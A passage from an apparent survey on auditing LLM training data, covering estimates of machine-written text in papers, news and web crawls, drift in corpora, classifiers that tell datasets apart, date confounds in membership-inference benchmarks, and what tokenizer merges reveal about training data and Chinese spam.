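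The projection matters most when nearly all papers contain a marker word. In the 251-word example, the expected share for 2025 was about 84 percent. If human authors had picked up some of these words and the right figure was 88 percent, the estimate would fall from 68 percent to about 58. This may have happened, since there is some evidence that words favoured by ChatGPT have become more common in speech. Authors may also avoid words that readers associate with ChatGPT. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a finding by Geng and Trotta that some of the best-known markers later declined while others kept rising. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect human vocabulary to change less, and more slowly, than text that models edit directly.

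Two other studies tested parts of the assumption. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that straight lines fitted to word frequencies up to 2021 also predicted the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. This gives the assumption some support, but the test covers less than a year, and the estimate for December 2025 needs a three-year projection. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) used the words "red", "blue" and "yellow" as a control because there is no obvious reason for language models to overuse them. The number of 2024 papers containing these words exceeded the projection by only 0.6 percent of all papers that year. A change in how the database indexed papers would probably have affected the counts for the colour words too.

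Changes in who is writing are harder to rule out, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) warns that a raw shift in vocabulary mixes them with changes in how people write. In 2022, 92 percent of papers from mostly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the 251 markers, compared with 79 percent of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96 and 95 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37 percent of the papers from mostly English-speaking countries and 72 percent of the others were machine-written. Editing may explain part of the gap, because native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting words that models overuse.

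*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) separates style from topic by comparing old papers with versions that a language model paraphrased. Both versions cover the same topics, so differences in vocabulary must come from the rewriting. This supports attributing the stylistic part of the recent shift to language models. In the same study, 45 percent of the significant changes in word frequency were decreases, which a count of excess words misses.

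### News in 34 languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from scientific English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for a similar change in news. He gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 real sentences in each language and compared its completions with the real second halves. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and in 16 of the real second halves. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

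Juzek then took the 20 most overused content words in each language and compared their frequency in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by 15.1 percent on average, while the frequency of control words, which the model used about as often as journalists, fell by 4.5 percent. The overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with increases of 71 percent in German and 26 percent in English, but their frequency fell by 33 percent in Persian and 30 percent in Japanese. All 34 changes were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 7.1 billion tokens.

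These percentages measure increases in word frequency, not the share of text written by machines. If a model uses a group of words 100 times as often as journalists do, its text needs to make up only about 0.15 percent of the news to raise their frequency by 15 percent. Light editing of many articles could produce the same rise. Juzek also had no record of which newspaper each sentence came from, so he couldn't check whether the mix of sources had changed. He excluded Hungarian after finding that computer code and markup in the data had produced a spurious increase. The overall pattern across languages is more convincing than the figure for any single language.

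### Drift in training corpora

Web corpora were changing long before ChatGPT. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, divided three English corpora by crawl year: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). In all three, the median document became longer and the text became easier to compress, which usually means more repetitive. Longer documents may explain some of the change in compressibility, since a compression program finds more repetition in a long text than in a short one. The distributions of token frequencies, topics and parts of speech also moved steadily away from those of 2013.

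By one numerical measure of meaning, a single corpus drifted about as far over the years as DCLM-Baseline was from Nemotron-CC in 2013. The average document scores from FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM-Baseline's own quality classifiers hardly changed from year to year, so a change in how strictly the filters worked is unlikely to explain the drift.

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether the drift affects models. They trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of each corpus, then measured how well it predicted text from every other year. Some years are easier to predict than others, so they subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year itself:

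excess error = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t for a model trained on text from year s. The excess grew steadily with the distance between the two years, and it was larger when a model trained on an earlier year predicted later text than the other way round. The differences in the profiles are therefore associated with higher prediction error in the trained models, though the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible.

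The trend began in 2013, so machine-written text can't have started it but may have sped it up. In FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, the average score from a detector of machine-written text was flat until late 2022. It then rose sharply, as did the frequency of four telltale expressions, including "delve" and "rich tapestry".

### When the collector changes

The sharpest change in the mix of topics came in 2017, in all three corpora. The number of distinct websites doubled that year in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl had widened its crawl, while the web itself had not tripled in size. Common Crawl's *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) announced that the crawler had added all the pages it could reach within two links of the million most popular sites, as ranked by the company Alexa. In the March crawl, Common Crawl added 600 million addresses near the home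 pages of the top 8 million sites, and a few months later it was drawing on the top 50 million. All three corpora start from the same crawls, so the same shift in each is not independent evidence that the web had changed.

Document lengths could also change because Common Crawl, which cut off pages at 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025, has since raised the limit to 5 MiB. The limit applies to the whole page, including its HTML, and the amount of readable text left after extraction varies. Truncated pages therefore don't create a spike in text lengths like the one at 8,194 characters in The Pile. Few pages exceed 1 MiB, so raising the limit should barely move the median, but it could noticeably lengthen the longest documents.

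An auditor can reduce the effect of a wider crawl by comparing only websites that appear in both years. If word frequencies on those sites have also shifted, the wider crawl can't be the whole explanation. It also helps to read the collector's release notes before interpreting other yearly figures, such as those for web spam in Chinese crawls. Differences in date between texts can also distort tests of whether a model trained on a particular text.

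### Estimates from detectors

Word excesses are hard to use on a crawl whose mix of sites keeps changing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead applied machine-text detectors to 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that a language model had written or edited text on about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year before 2025.

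Detectors make many mistakes, but the mixture equation used for word counts can also correct their estimate of the share of machine-written pages. Here q is the share of all pages that the detector flags, p_human is the share of human-written pages it flags (its false-positive rate), and p_LLM is the share of machine-written pages it flags (its sensitivity). If a detector flags 27 percent of pages, with a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent and a sensitivity of 72.5 percent, the corrected estimate is (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or 33 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more complex statistical model, which lets the error rates vary between kinds of page and accounts for uncertainty about those rates in its estimate.

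False positives were measured on crawls from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written. The main detector had been set to flag 1 percent of human-written text on a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5 percent of the old English pages and 28.5 percent of the old pages that mixed English with another language. Website templates seem to have triggered many of these errors. A stronger commercial detector flagged only two of the 20,100 old pages it checked, which supports treating the flags on old pages as mistakes.

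Sensitivity is the weaker part of the correction. Nobody has a labelled sample of machine-written web pages, so Visokay and colleagues had to take it from benchmarks. For languages other than English, the main detector caught only 36 percent of machine-written texts, so the correction counts each flagged page as almost three. If the detector catches half of such pages on the real web, the estimate for non-English pages would fall from 17 percent to about 12 or 13. The English estimate of 33 percent is better supported because it draws on several benchmarks. But the second detector, meant as an independent check on English pages, was barely better than chance on web text, so the result depends largely on one detector.

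Other published figures are often higher because they cover different pages. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by Dolezal and colleagues that classified about 35 percent of new English pages as machine-written or machine-assisted by mid-2025. A crawl also contains older pages written by people, which lower the overall share. The 24 percent applies to pages with at least 500 characters of text, before filtering or deduplication, so the share in a finished training corpus could be higher or lower.

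### What each method can see

Word counts can reveal light editing by a language model that a detector would miss in any single document, because small changes add up over a million papers. They also need no examples of machine-written text. But they can't identify which documents to remove. They work best when the writing is similar from year to year, as in biomedical papers, and when there are several years of data from before ChatGPT.

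A detector gives a result for each page, so Visokay and colleagues could break down the total by type of site. They estimate that 29.5 percent of .com pages were machine-written, compared with about 6 percent of .gov and .edu pages. The estimated share was 27.5 percent for the least-linked sites and 11.6 percent for the most-linked. A developer could use these results to choose sources, or could remove flagged pages, though this would also remove some human writing. An excess of "delve" in the whole crawl would not show which sources or pages to exclude.

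Both methods use text from before late 2022 as their baseline for human writing, so both could give wrong results if people start to write more like language models. The projected word frequencies would then be too low, and a detector would flag more human-written pages than it did in the old crawls. Visokay and colleagues allow for a single change in the detectors' error rates after 2021, but they had to assume how large it might plausibly be. Measuring it directly would require a large sample of recent web pages known to have been written without a model's help.

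## Telling datasets apart by their words

Auditors can compare corpora by training a classifier to identify which corpus a text came from, then testing it on an equal number of unseen texts from each. With three corpora, guessing gives an accuracy of 33 percent. Torralba and Efros devised this experiment for image collections in 2011. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, applied it to seven corpora built from Common Crawl: C4, FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, RefinedWeb, RedPajama-V2, DCLM-Baseline and the web pages in Dolma.

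Their classifier was a 160-million-parameter language model trained on 160 million tokens from each corpus. It assigned 74.8 percent of texts from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb to the right corpus, although the developers of all three had used similar filters. For pairs of corpora, accuracy ranged from 69 percent for C4 and Dolma to 99 percent for FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline.

Accuracy this far above chance proves that the corpora differ, and for two corpora it sets a minimum on how much they differ. The classifier was right 87.4 percent of the time on C4 and FineWeb. If it did equally well on both, it labeled 87.4 percent of FineWeb's texts and 12.6 percent of C4's as "FineWeb", a gap of 74.8 points. The total variation distance between the corpora is the largest such gap any rule could produce, so it is at least 2 × 0.874 − 1, or 0.748. A better classifier might find a larger gap. When Mansour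 and Heckel trained a much bigger model on 80 million tokens per corpus, it reached 82 percent in the three-way test, compared with 73 percent for the small one.

The classifier's accuracy doesn't show which corpus is better. DCLM-Baseline is easy to recognise partly because its text extractor often put blank lines between sentences. The classifier could tell both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu from C4 more than 92 percent of the time. Yet of the seven single-corpus models, the one trained on DCLM-Baseline did best on Paloma (perplexity 42), a benchmark of how well models predict text from many different sources, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu did worst (66).

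People find the task hard. Two machine-learning researchers looked through several texts from C4 and FineWeb, then labelled 50 new ones from each with an average accuracy of 63 percent. The classifier had some advantage over them because it had trained on roughly half a million texts. Still, the result suggests that reading a few samples from two corpora is a poor way to find out whether they differ.

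### What the classifier picks up on

To find out what gives a text away, Mansour and Heckel removed some of the clues from C4 and FineWeb and trained a new classifier each time:

| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model, sentence by sentence | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
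| Original words, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
| Word frequencies alone | 63.5% |

Removing the formatting lowered accuracy by 15 points, so layout is an important clue. C4's punctuation rule, which FineWeb's developers did not adopt, is probably one reason the layouts differ. The third kind of rewriting lowered accuracy further, but it also shortened the average FineWeb text from 621 tokens to 489, and shorter texts are harder to classify. Part of that further drop may therefore be due to length rather than formatting.

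The last row is the closest to a word-frequency profile. The classifier used only the number of times each word occurred in a text, so its input was identical for "I like apples but not bananas" and "I like bananas but not apples". It still scored 13.5 points above chance, a little over a third of the full classifier's margin of 37.4. Word frequencies reflect vocabulary and, through it, subject matter, but not layout or word order. The rest of the margin can't all be attributed to layout and word order, because the clues overlap and the word-count method is also a simpler kind of classifier.

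Whole corpora can differ very clearly even when accuracy on single texts is 63.5 percent. A 300-word web page is a small sample of its corpus's vocabulary, while a profile averages over millions of pages. Several pages by different people are also better evidence about a corpus than one long page. In the three-way test, joining several texts from one corpus into passages of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 95 percent, about 10 points higher than for single texts of nearly that length.

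A single text is especially weak evidence of which corpus it came from when two corpora contain the same kinds of text in different proportions. Suppose one corpus is 60 percent news and 40 percent forum posts, and another is the reverse. Even a classifier that recognises news perfectly can do no better than assign all news to the first corpus and all forum posts to the second, which is right 60 percent of the time. The distances between whole profiles described earlier suit this case better.

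### From the corpus to the model

Mansour and Heckel also tested whether these differences carry over to text generated by models trained on the data. They used three public models, one trained only on RefinedWeb, one only on DCLM-Baseline and one only on FineWeb-Edu. They prompted each model with one token and collected 8,192 generated texts. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.2 percent of these texts to the right corpus, almost the same as its 89.8 percent on real text.

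The classifier had never trained on the models' output, so it can't have learned each model's quirks. But the three corpora included the two most distinctive datasets, and C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb would have been a harder test. The classifier also saw complete texts, including their layout, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in word frequencies survives training.

An auditor could use a classifier that tells datasets apart to estimate the composition of an undisclosed corpus. Mansour and Heckel tried this on two models whose training mixtures were public, sorting 2,048 generated texts from each model by likely source. The estimated shares were close to the true ones for most sources, but the classifier mistook some other Common Crawl text for C4.

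### When the test texts give themselves away

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Authors might use it to find out whether a developer trained on their books, and auditors might use it to look for benchmark questions in a corpus they can't search. Most methods rely on models' tendency to predict text better if they have trained on it. The simplest uses the model's perplexity on the text, while another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the tokens that the model gave the lowest probabilities.

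To test such a method, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Developers of closed models don't publish lists of either, so researchers have often sorted texts by date. WikiMIA, a popular test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. BookMIA takes its members from books that GPT-3 seems to have memorised and its non-members from books first published in 2023 or later.

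These sets are in effect two small corpora from different periods, and a classifier can tell them apart without consulting any model. Two teams showed this within a week of each other in 2024. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple word-count classifier on 80 percent of the texts and tested it on the rest:

| Test set | Measure | Best published method | Word counts alone |
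|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found, with 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |

In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) used word counts to tell members from non-members, with AUCs of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA. AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The most useful words for WikiMIA were years, such as "2014" and "2023". For BookMIA they included "didn" and "wasn", apparently because the newer texts format contractions differently.

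Das and colleagues matched or beat the best published result on each of eight test sets for text and image models, using methods that ignored the model. A method could score well on WikiMIA just by responding to the age of a text, so its score there is not evidence that it detects training data. The published methods may still detect training data, since these results don't prove otherwise.

Matching members and non-members on an obvious variable, such as publication date, may not be enough. One earlier team built a test set from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, using only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the non-members were added to the site later, after Project Gutenberg had changed the text it puts at the front of each book, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with ones ending in ".html". Das and colleagues used such details in the first 1,000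 characters to identify 55 percent of members with 1 percent false positives, compared with 19 percent for the best published method. Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of every book, and word counts still distinguished members from non-members with an AUC of 0.89, partly because books added later contained fewer racial slurs and old spellings.

Researchers kept using tests of this kind after 2024. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent test sets it examined. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges the problem with WikiMIA but still uses the benchmark because there are few alternatives for closed models.

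### Random splits and matched texts

The cleanest remedy is to split one pool of texts at random before training. The Pile has a random test set, and several open models have been trained on the rest. On seven parts of The Pile, Meeus and colleagues got AUCs of 0.48 to 0.55 from word counts, about the same as guessing. They then ran 11 published methods on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the results fell to between 0.47 and 0.54.

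A random test set isn't necessary if developers shuffle their data before training and save copies of the model along the way. For each copy, the texts used before it was saved are members and the later texts are non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with models trained on The Pile. Word counts gave an AUC of 0.505, and none of the six published methods did significantly better than chance on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

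Cleaning the data after the split can undo the benefit. Held-out texts often share passages with the training data, and the texts that remain after the overlapping ones are removed tend to be unusual. Meeus and colleagues measured a rise in word-count AUC from 0.51 to 0.86 after strict removal of overlapping code files from GitHub.

Where no random split exists, researchers can choose members that resemble the non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of the OLMo 2 models for sets of texts with nearly the same token frequencies as the non-members, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. It also matched length and, where possible, date and quality. A word-count classifier then scored between 0.48 and 0.52 in all nine kinds of text.

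On these matched sets, the best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. Much of that score came from collections of maths problems written for training or testing models. On the other kinds of text, even the more effective methods averaged only 0.59.

Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with random ones, which raised some AUCs and lowered others, by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for plain perplexity and fell by 0.31 for a method that adjusts for how well the text compresses. A mismatch in vocabulary can therefore hide real evidence of training as well as create false evidence, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

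### A guarantee that depends on exchangeability

Even a sound method produces only a score, and an auditor has to decide how high a score is suspicious. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published a procedure for this in November 2026. It divides each document into passages, combines several measures of how well the model predicts each passage, and merges the results into one score in a way that lets a few striking passages count heavily. It then compares the score with those of calibration documents, which the auditor knows were not in the training data:

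p = (1 + number of calibration documents with at least as high a score) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration documents. If 2 out of 99 score at least as high as the suspect document, p is 0.03. A standard correction for multiple tests uses the p-values to choose which documents to flag, keeping the expected share of false accusations among them below a set limit, such as 10 percent. A separate test checks whether the scores of the whole collection differ from those of the calibration documents.

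The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that if a suspect document was not in the training data, swapping its score with that of any calibration document leaves the joint probability distribution of the scores unchanged. With 99 calibration documents and no ties, the suspect's rank is then equally likely to be any of 100 positions, so a p-value of 0.03 or less occurs by chance 3 percent of the time. If exchangeability fails, Niu and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate can rise by at most δ, the total variation distance between the real joint distribution of the scores and an exchangeable one. With a δ of 0.1, a test meant to have 5 percent false positives could have up to 15 percent. The bound is useful in theory, but an auditor will seldom know δ.

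On scientific papers from The Pile, where the split was random, the procedure had an AUC of 0.76 and found 15.6 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate. When half the papers in a collection were members, the test of the whole collection detected a difference about 75 percent of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. Even when every paper was a member, the list of suspected members included only 11 to 13 percent of them.

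The procedure can't correct for poorly chosen calibration documents. Niu and colleagues also tested it on books labelled by date, treating those from 2021 or earlier as likely members and those from 2023 as non-members. An older book that the developer never used would still differ from the 2023 books in style and vocabulary, so there is little reason to expect their scores to be exchangeable. Niu and colleagues suggest elsewhere that texts published after a model's release can serve as non-members, but they leave open how to correct for differences in date.

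### Comparing profiles first

Before trusting a membership result, an auditor should compare the word profiles of the suspect texts and the non-members. The auditor can train a classifier on word counts to tell the two sets apart, test it on held-out texts, and check which words it relies on most. If its AUC is well above 0.5, a high membership score may reflect vocabulary instead of training, and the auditor needs better-matched non-members. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) likewise requires that someone who sees only the texts do no better than chance at telling which set each came from. Sets split by date or source fail this test. For benchmarks, the auditor can commission new questions that closely match the old ones, as researchers did with GSM1k, a counterpart to the school maths benchmark GSM8K.

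A word-count AUC near 0.5 is necessary but not sufficient to show that two datasets match, since a stronger classifier might still find a difference. Word counts also miss layout, and a classifier that uses only each word's share of the text misses length. A difference in length alone can break an audit's guaranteed limit on false accusations. When Niu and colleagues audited medical questions and answers using a calibration set with too many long answers, the share of false accusations exceeded the 10 percent limit in collections with few members. A histogram of answer lengths would have shown the mismatch before the audit.

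## What tokenizers reveal about published and unpublished training data

Developers who keep their training text secret often publish the tokenizer, because customers need it to estimate what a query will cost. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary by counting pairs of neighbouring characters in a body of text, so the tokenizer preserves some information about frequencies in that text. An auditor can therefore use the tokenizer to study an unpublished corpus.

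### How byte-pair encoding chooses its tokens

Take the sentence "the hen then sat on the hat". Before byte-pair encoding (BPE) merges anything, it splits the text at the spaces, so that no token can span two words, and then splits each word into letters. (Real tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text.) The merges then go as follows, with a new count of all pairs before each one:

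| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | Text after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 4 | t·he he·n t·he·n s·a·t o·n t·he h·a·t |
| 2 | t + he | 3 | the he·n the·n s·a·t o·n the h·a·t |
| 3 | a + t | 2 | the he·n the·n s·at o·n the h·at |

Every remaining pair now occurs once, so training can stop. Training a commercial tokenizer involves 100,000 merges or more. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

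The list of merges alone shows that no pair in the original text was more frequent than "h" with "e", and that after this merge no pair was more frequent than "t" with "he". The text "the fat cat sat on that hat" would have produced a different list, starting with the merge of "a" with "t". *Train It and Forget It* (2025), a paper on merge lists, points out that the list contains more information than the vocabulary alone, which doesn't record the order of the merges or how each token was put together.

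### From merges to shares

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating the composition of a tokenizer's training data from its merges. For example, the 52nd merge in the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is common in computer code and rare in prose, so the data must have included a lot of code. The method makes this kind of inference numerically, using thousands of merges at once.

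The auditor needs a sample of text from each category, such as each language. Let aᵢ be the unknown share of category i, and let cᵢ(p) be the frequency of pair p in the sample of that category, after applying all the earlier merges. If the tokenizer's next merge is m, then for every other pair p

Σ aᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ aᵢ cᵢ(p)

Suppose that a tokenizer's data is a mixture of English and Spanish, and that only four pairs matter. These invented figures are occurrences per thousand bytes:

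| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 0 |
| de | 5 | 25 |
| in | 20 | 5 |
| os | 4 | 24 |

The pairs have no letters in common, so merging one doesn't change the counts of the others. Let a be the English share. If "th" is the first merge, it must be at least as frequent as "de", so 30a ≥ 5a + 25(1 − a) and a is at least 50 percent. If "de" comes second, ahead of "in", a is at most 57.1 percent. If "in" comes third, ahead of "os", a is at least 54.3 percent. Together, the three merges put the English share between 54.3 and 57.1 percent.

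With real samples, the inequalities can contradict each other. If the auditor's English sample has "th" only 23 times per thousand bytes, the first merge requires an English share of at least 58.1 percent, while the second still allows at most 57.1. Hayase and colleagues therefore add slack, a non-negative amount by which an inequality may fail:

v(m) + v(p) + Σ aᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ aᵢ cᵢ(p)

There is one slack variable for each merge and one for each competing pair, and the method picks the shares that minimise the total slack. This is a linear programme, a standard problem in which the constraints and the quantity to minimise are weighted sums of the unknowns. The full programme can have tens of billions of constraints, so the solver starts with a few, adds those that its answer violates, and repeats. For commercial tokenizers this can take up to a day.

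### Accuracy on known mixtures

To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on random mixtures whose shares they knew, using 10 gigabytes of text for each. They compared it with two simpler approaches. One looks at how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category, and the other assigns each token to the category where it is most common and counts the tokens. Their published errors for mixtures of five categories convert to these typical errors, in percentage points:

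| Method | Natural languages | Programming languages | Kinds of English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Compactness of encoding | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Counting tokens by category | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Merge order | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

Different kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, are the hardest to separate because they share most of their vocabulary. The results also depend on how closely the samples resemble the tokenizers' training data. When that data was web text in ten languages but the samples came from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. Estimates with that error are still usable for languages, but a poor sample could distort the results more for kinds of English text, where the differences are smaller.

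Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers, with 116 categories. The table gives some of their estimates (the figure for code in Gemma is what remains after the other two):

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages | Books, as part of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 62.6% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8% | 57.5% | 3.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-NeoX | 82.1% | 15.2% | 2.7% | 26.3% |
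| Gemma | 45.7% | 25.9% | 28.4% | 12.8% |

For GPT-4o, the estimated share of languages other than English was 39 percent, about twelve times the share for GPT-3.5.

### Is the tokenizer's data the model's data?

These figures describe the text used to train the tokenizer. They describe the model's training corpus only if the developer used similar text for both, and the evidence on that is mixed.

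For GPT-2, the tokenizer's training data seems to match the model's. OpenAI trained the model on web pages filtered to be in English, and the estimate for its tokenizer is 99.1 percent English. For Meta's first Llama model, the languages match but the sources don't. Meta reported that about 82 percent of the model's data came from web crawls and 4.5 percent from books, while the estimates for the tokenizer are 11 percent web text and 23 percent books. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, with more books because their vocabulary is more standard. That may be right, but the method is weakest at separating kinds of English text. It also estimated that books made up between 7 and 26 percent of the data for every tokenizer they studied, including GPT-2's, whose data was supposed to be web pages. Part of the estimated book share could be an error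 common to all the estimates.

Llama 3 is a clearer counterexample. Its first 100,000 merges are copied from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so they reflect OpenAI's data, not Meta's. Meta added another 27,744 merges, and the text used to learn them is estimated to be 48.5 percent non-English. Meta said just over 5 percent of the model's own training corpus was non-English. The developers chose the text for the extra merges to cover other languages.

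Developers often reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 has the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, and OLMo's and Pythia's come from GPT-NeoX. An auditor should therefore first check whether a tokenizer is older than the model. Even a new tokenizer's merges are better evidence of which languages and formats the developer planned for than of their exact shares in the final corpus.

### Rare tokens and single websites

Rare tokens are better evidence than merge order of whether a particular website was in the data, because a single site hardly changes the ranking of common pairs but can determine whether a rare string becomes a token. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token, and it appears 200 times on a site and 900 times in the rest of the corpus. The string becomes a token only if the site is included.

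*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) was the first study to test this kind of inference. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, improved on it by measuring how much of a site's text falls on rare tokens and comparing the result with the same measurement from tokenizers trained without that site. They tested the method on 4,133 websites from C4, half of them in the tokenizer's training data. The AUC was 0.750 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.875 for one of 200,000, which has room for more rare strings. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the method found 24 percent of the included sites with the smaller vocabulary and 37 percent with the larger.

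Sites were randomly included or excluded, so the method can't have succeeded by recognising newer text, which is possible in many tests of membership inference. But an auditor needs to know how the developer trained the tokenizer and have similar text for training the comparison tokenizers, and may well lack one or both when the model is closed.

### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Chinese speakers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from pornography and gambling sites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had a team of experts and students label all the tokens with more than two Chinese characters, using search results where the meaning was unclear. They classified 773 of these tokens, or 46.6 percent, as polluted. Of the polluted tokens, 459 concerned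 gambling and 219 concerned adult content. The rest included phrases such as "watch online", which are typical of spam pages but harmless in themselves.

The 46.6 percent is a share of vocabulary entries, so each token counts once, however often it occurs in the text. Small vocabularies also make comparisons difficult. Zhang and colleagues found no polluted tokens in GPT-3.5's tokenizer and take this as a possible sign of clean data, but that tokenizer has at most about 98 Chinese tokens of this length. Llama 3's vocabulary, which includes all of GPT-3.5's merges, has only about 104, and six of those are polluted.

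GPT-4o also handles these tokens badly. When asked to repeat a token, it succeeded with 96 percent of normal tokens and 54 percent of polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues think the spam was in the main training corpus but not in the later stages of training. Another possibility is that OpenAI trained the tokenizer on unfiltered text and removed much of the spam before training the model. In that case, the tokens would be weak evidence of what the model learned from.

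Zhang and colleagues estimated amounts of text from tokens by using the fact that BPE creates frequent tokens first and numbers them in order. They fitted a curve relating a token's number to its frequency in open corpora, much as one fits Zipf's law to ranks. Using the curve on mC4, they estimated that 3.13 percent of the Chinese part was polluted, against 2.14 percent by direct count, which is close enough for a rough total.

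Their estimate for GPT-4o is much less certain. One of GPT-4o's tokens is the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and from the token's number they infer that pages related to her made up about 0.5 percent of the Chinese training data. As a check, they mixed such pages into The Pile at that rate and trained a tokenizer, which gave the name a similar number (181,497, compared with 185,946 in GPT-4o). But The Pile is mostly English, so they tested a share of all text rather than a share of Chinese text. OpenAI's data is secret, so nobody outside the company can verify the estimate.

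They also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common word for "hello". The two tokens' numbers are only 1.4 percent apart, so the curve should give them almost the same frequency. The difference probably arises because the formula weights tokens by their length in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

### Auditing a corpus by training a tokenizer on it

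A year later, some of the same researchers reversed the procedure. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, train a new tokenizer on part of a corpus in order to find out what the corpus contains. There are four steps:

1. Read documents from the start of the corpus until the sample is large enough.
2. Train a BPE tokenizer on the sample and count how often each token occurs.
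3. Look up each token in a search engine, and have a language model use the results to label it as normal, adult, gambling, gaming, video or anomalous.
4. Add up the counts in each category.

Unlike a list of banned words, this method can find new spam phrases without anyone specifying them first, as long as they are frequent. With a 0.25 percent sample, the category shares had a relative error of 4.25 percent compared with the full data, and the analysis ran 148 times faster. The sample recovered only 77 percent of the tokens, but the missing ones were mostly rare.

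Reading from the start is quicker than sampling at random, and on Common Crawl text it was about as accurate. A corpus sorted by source or quality might give a different result.

These are the results for the Chinese parts of 11 open corpora, as percentages of tokens with at least three Chinese characters:

| Corpus | All polluted | Adult | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38 | 76.10 | 0.56 |
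| mC4 | 25.41 | 0.31 | 23.17 |
| HPLT | 4.95 | 1.95 | 1.61 |
| CulturaX | 3.36 | 0.15 | 2.45 |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ROOTS | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| WanJuan | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| MAP-CC | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| SkyPile | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CCI3 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| WuDao | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

CulturaX combines versions of mC4 and OSCAR, the two worst corpora in the table, so its cleaning seems to have removed most of the spam. The order of the last five corpora means little because the language model mislabelled 2.7 percent of tokens in a test, and a much lower error rate could account for all of a 0.5 percent figure.

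A blocklist made from one corpus would be of limited use for another, because 96 percent of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora appeared in only one corpus.

Zhang and colleagues also audited Common Crawl itself, taking 1 percent of the Chinese text from each February crawl:

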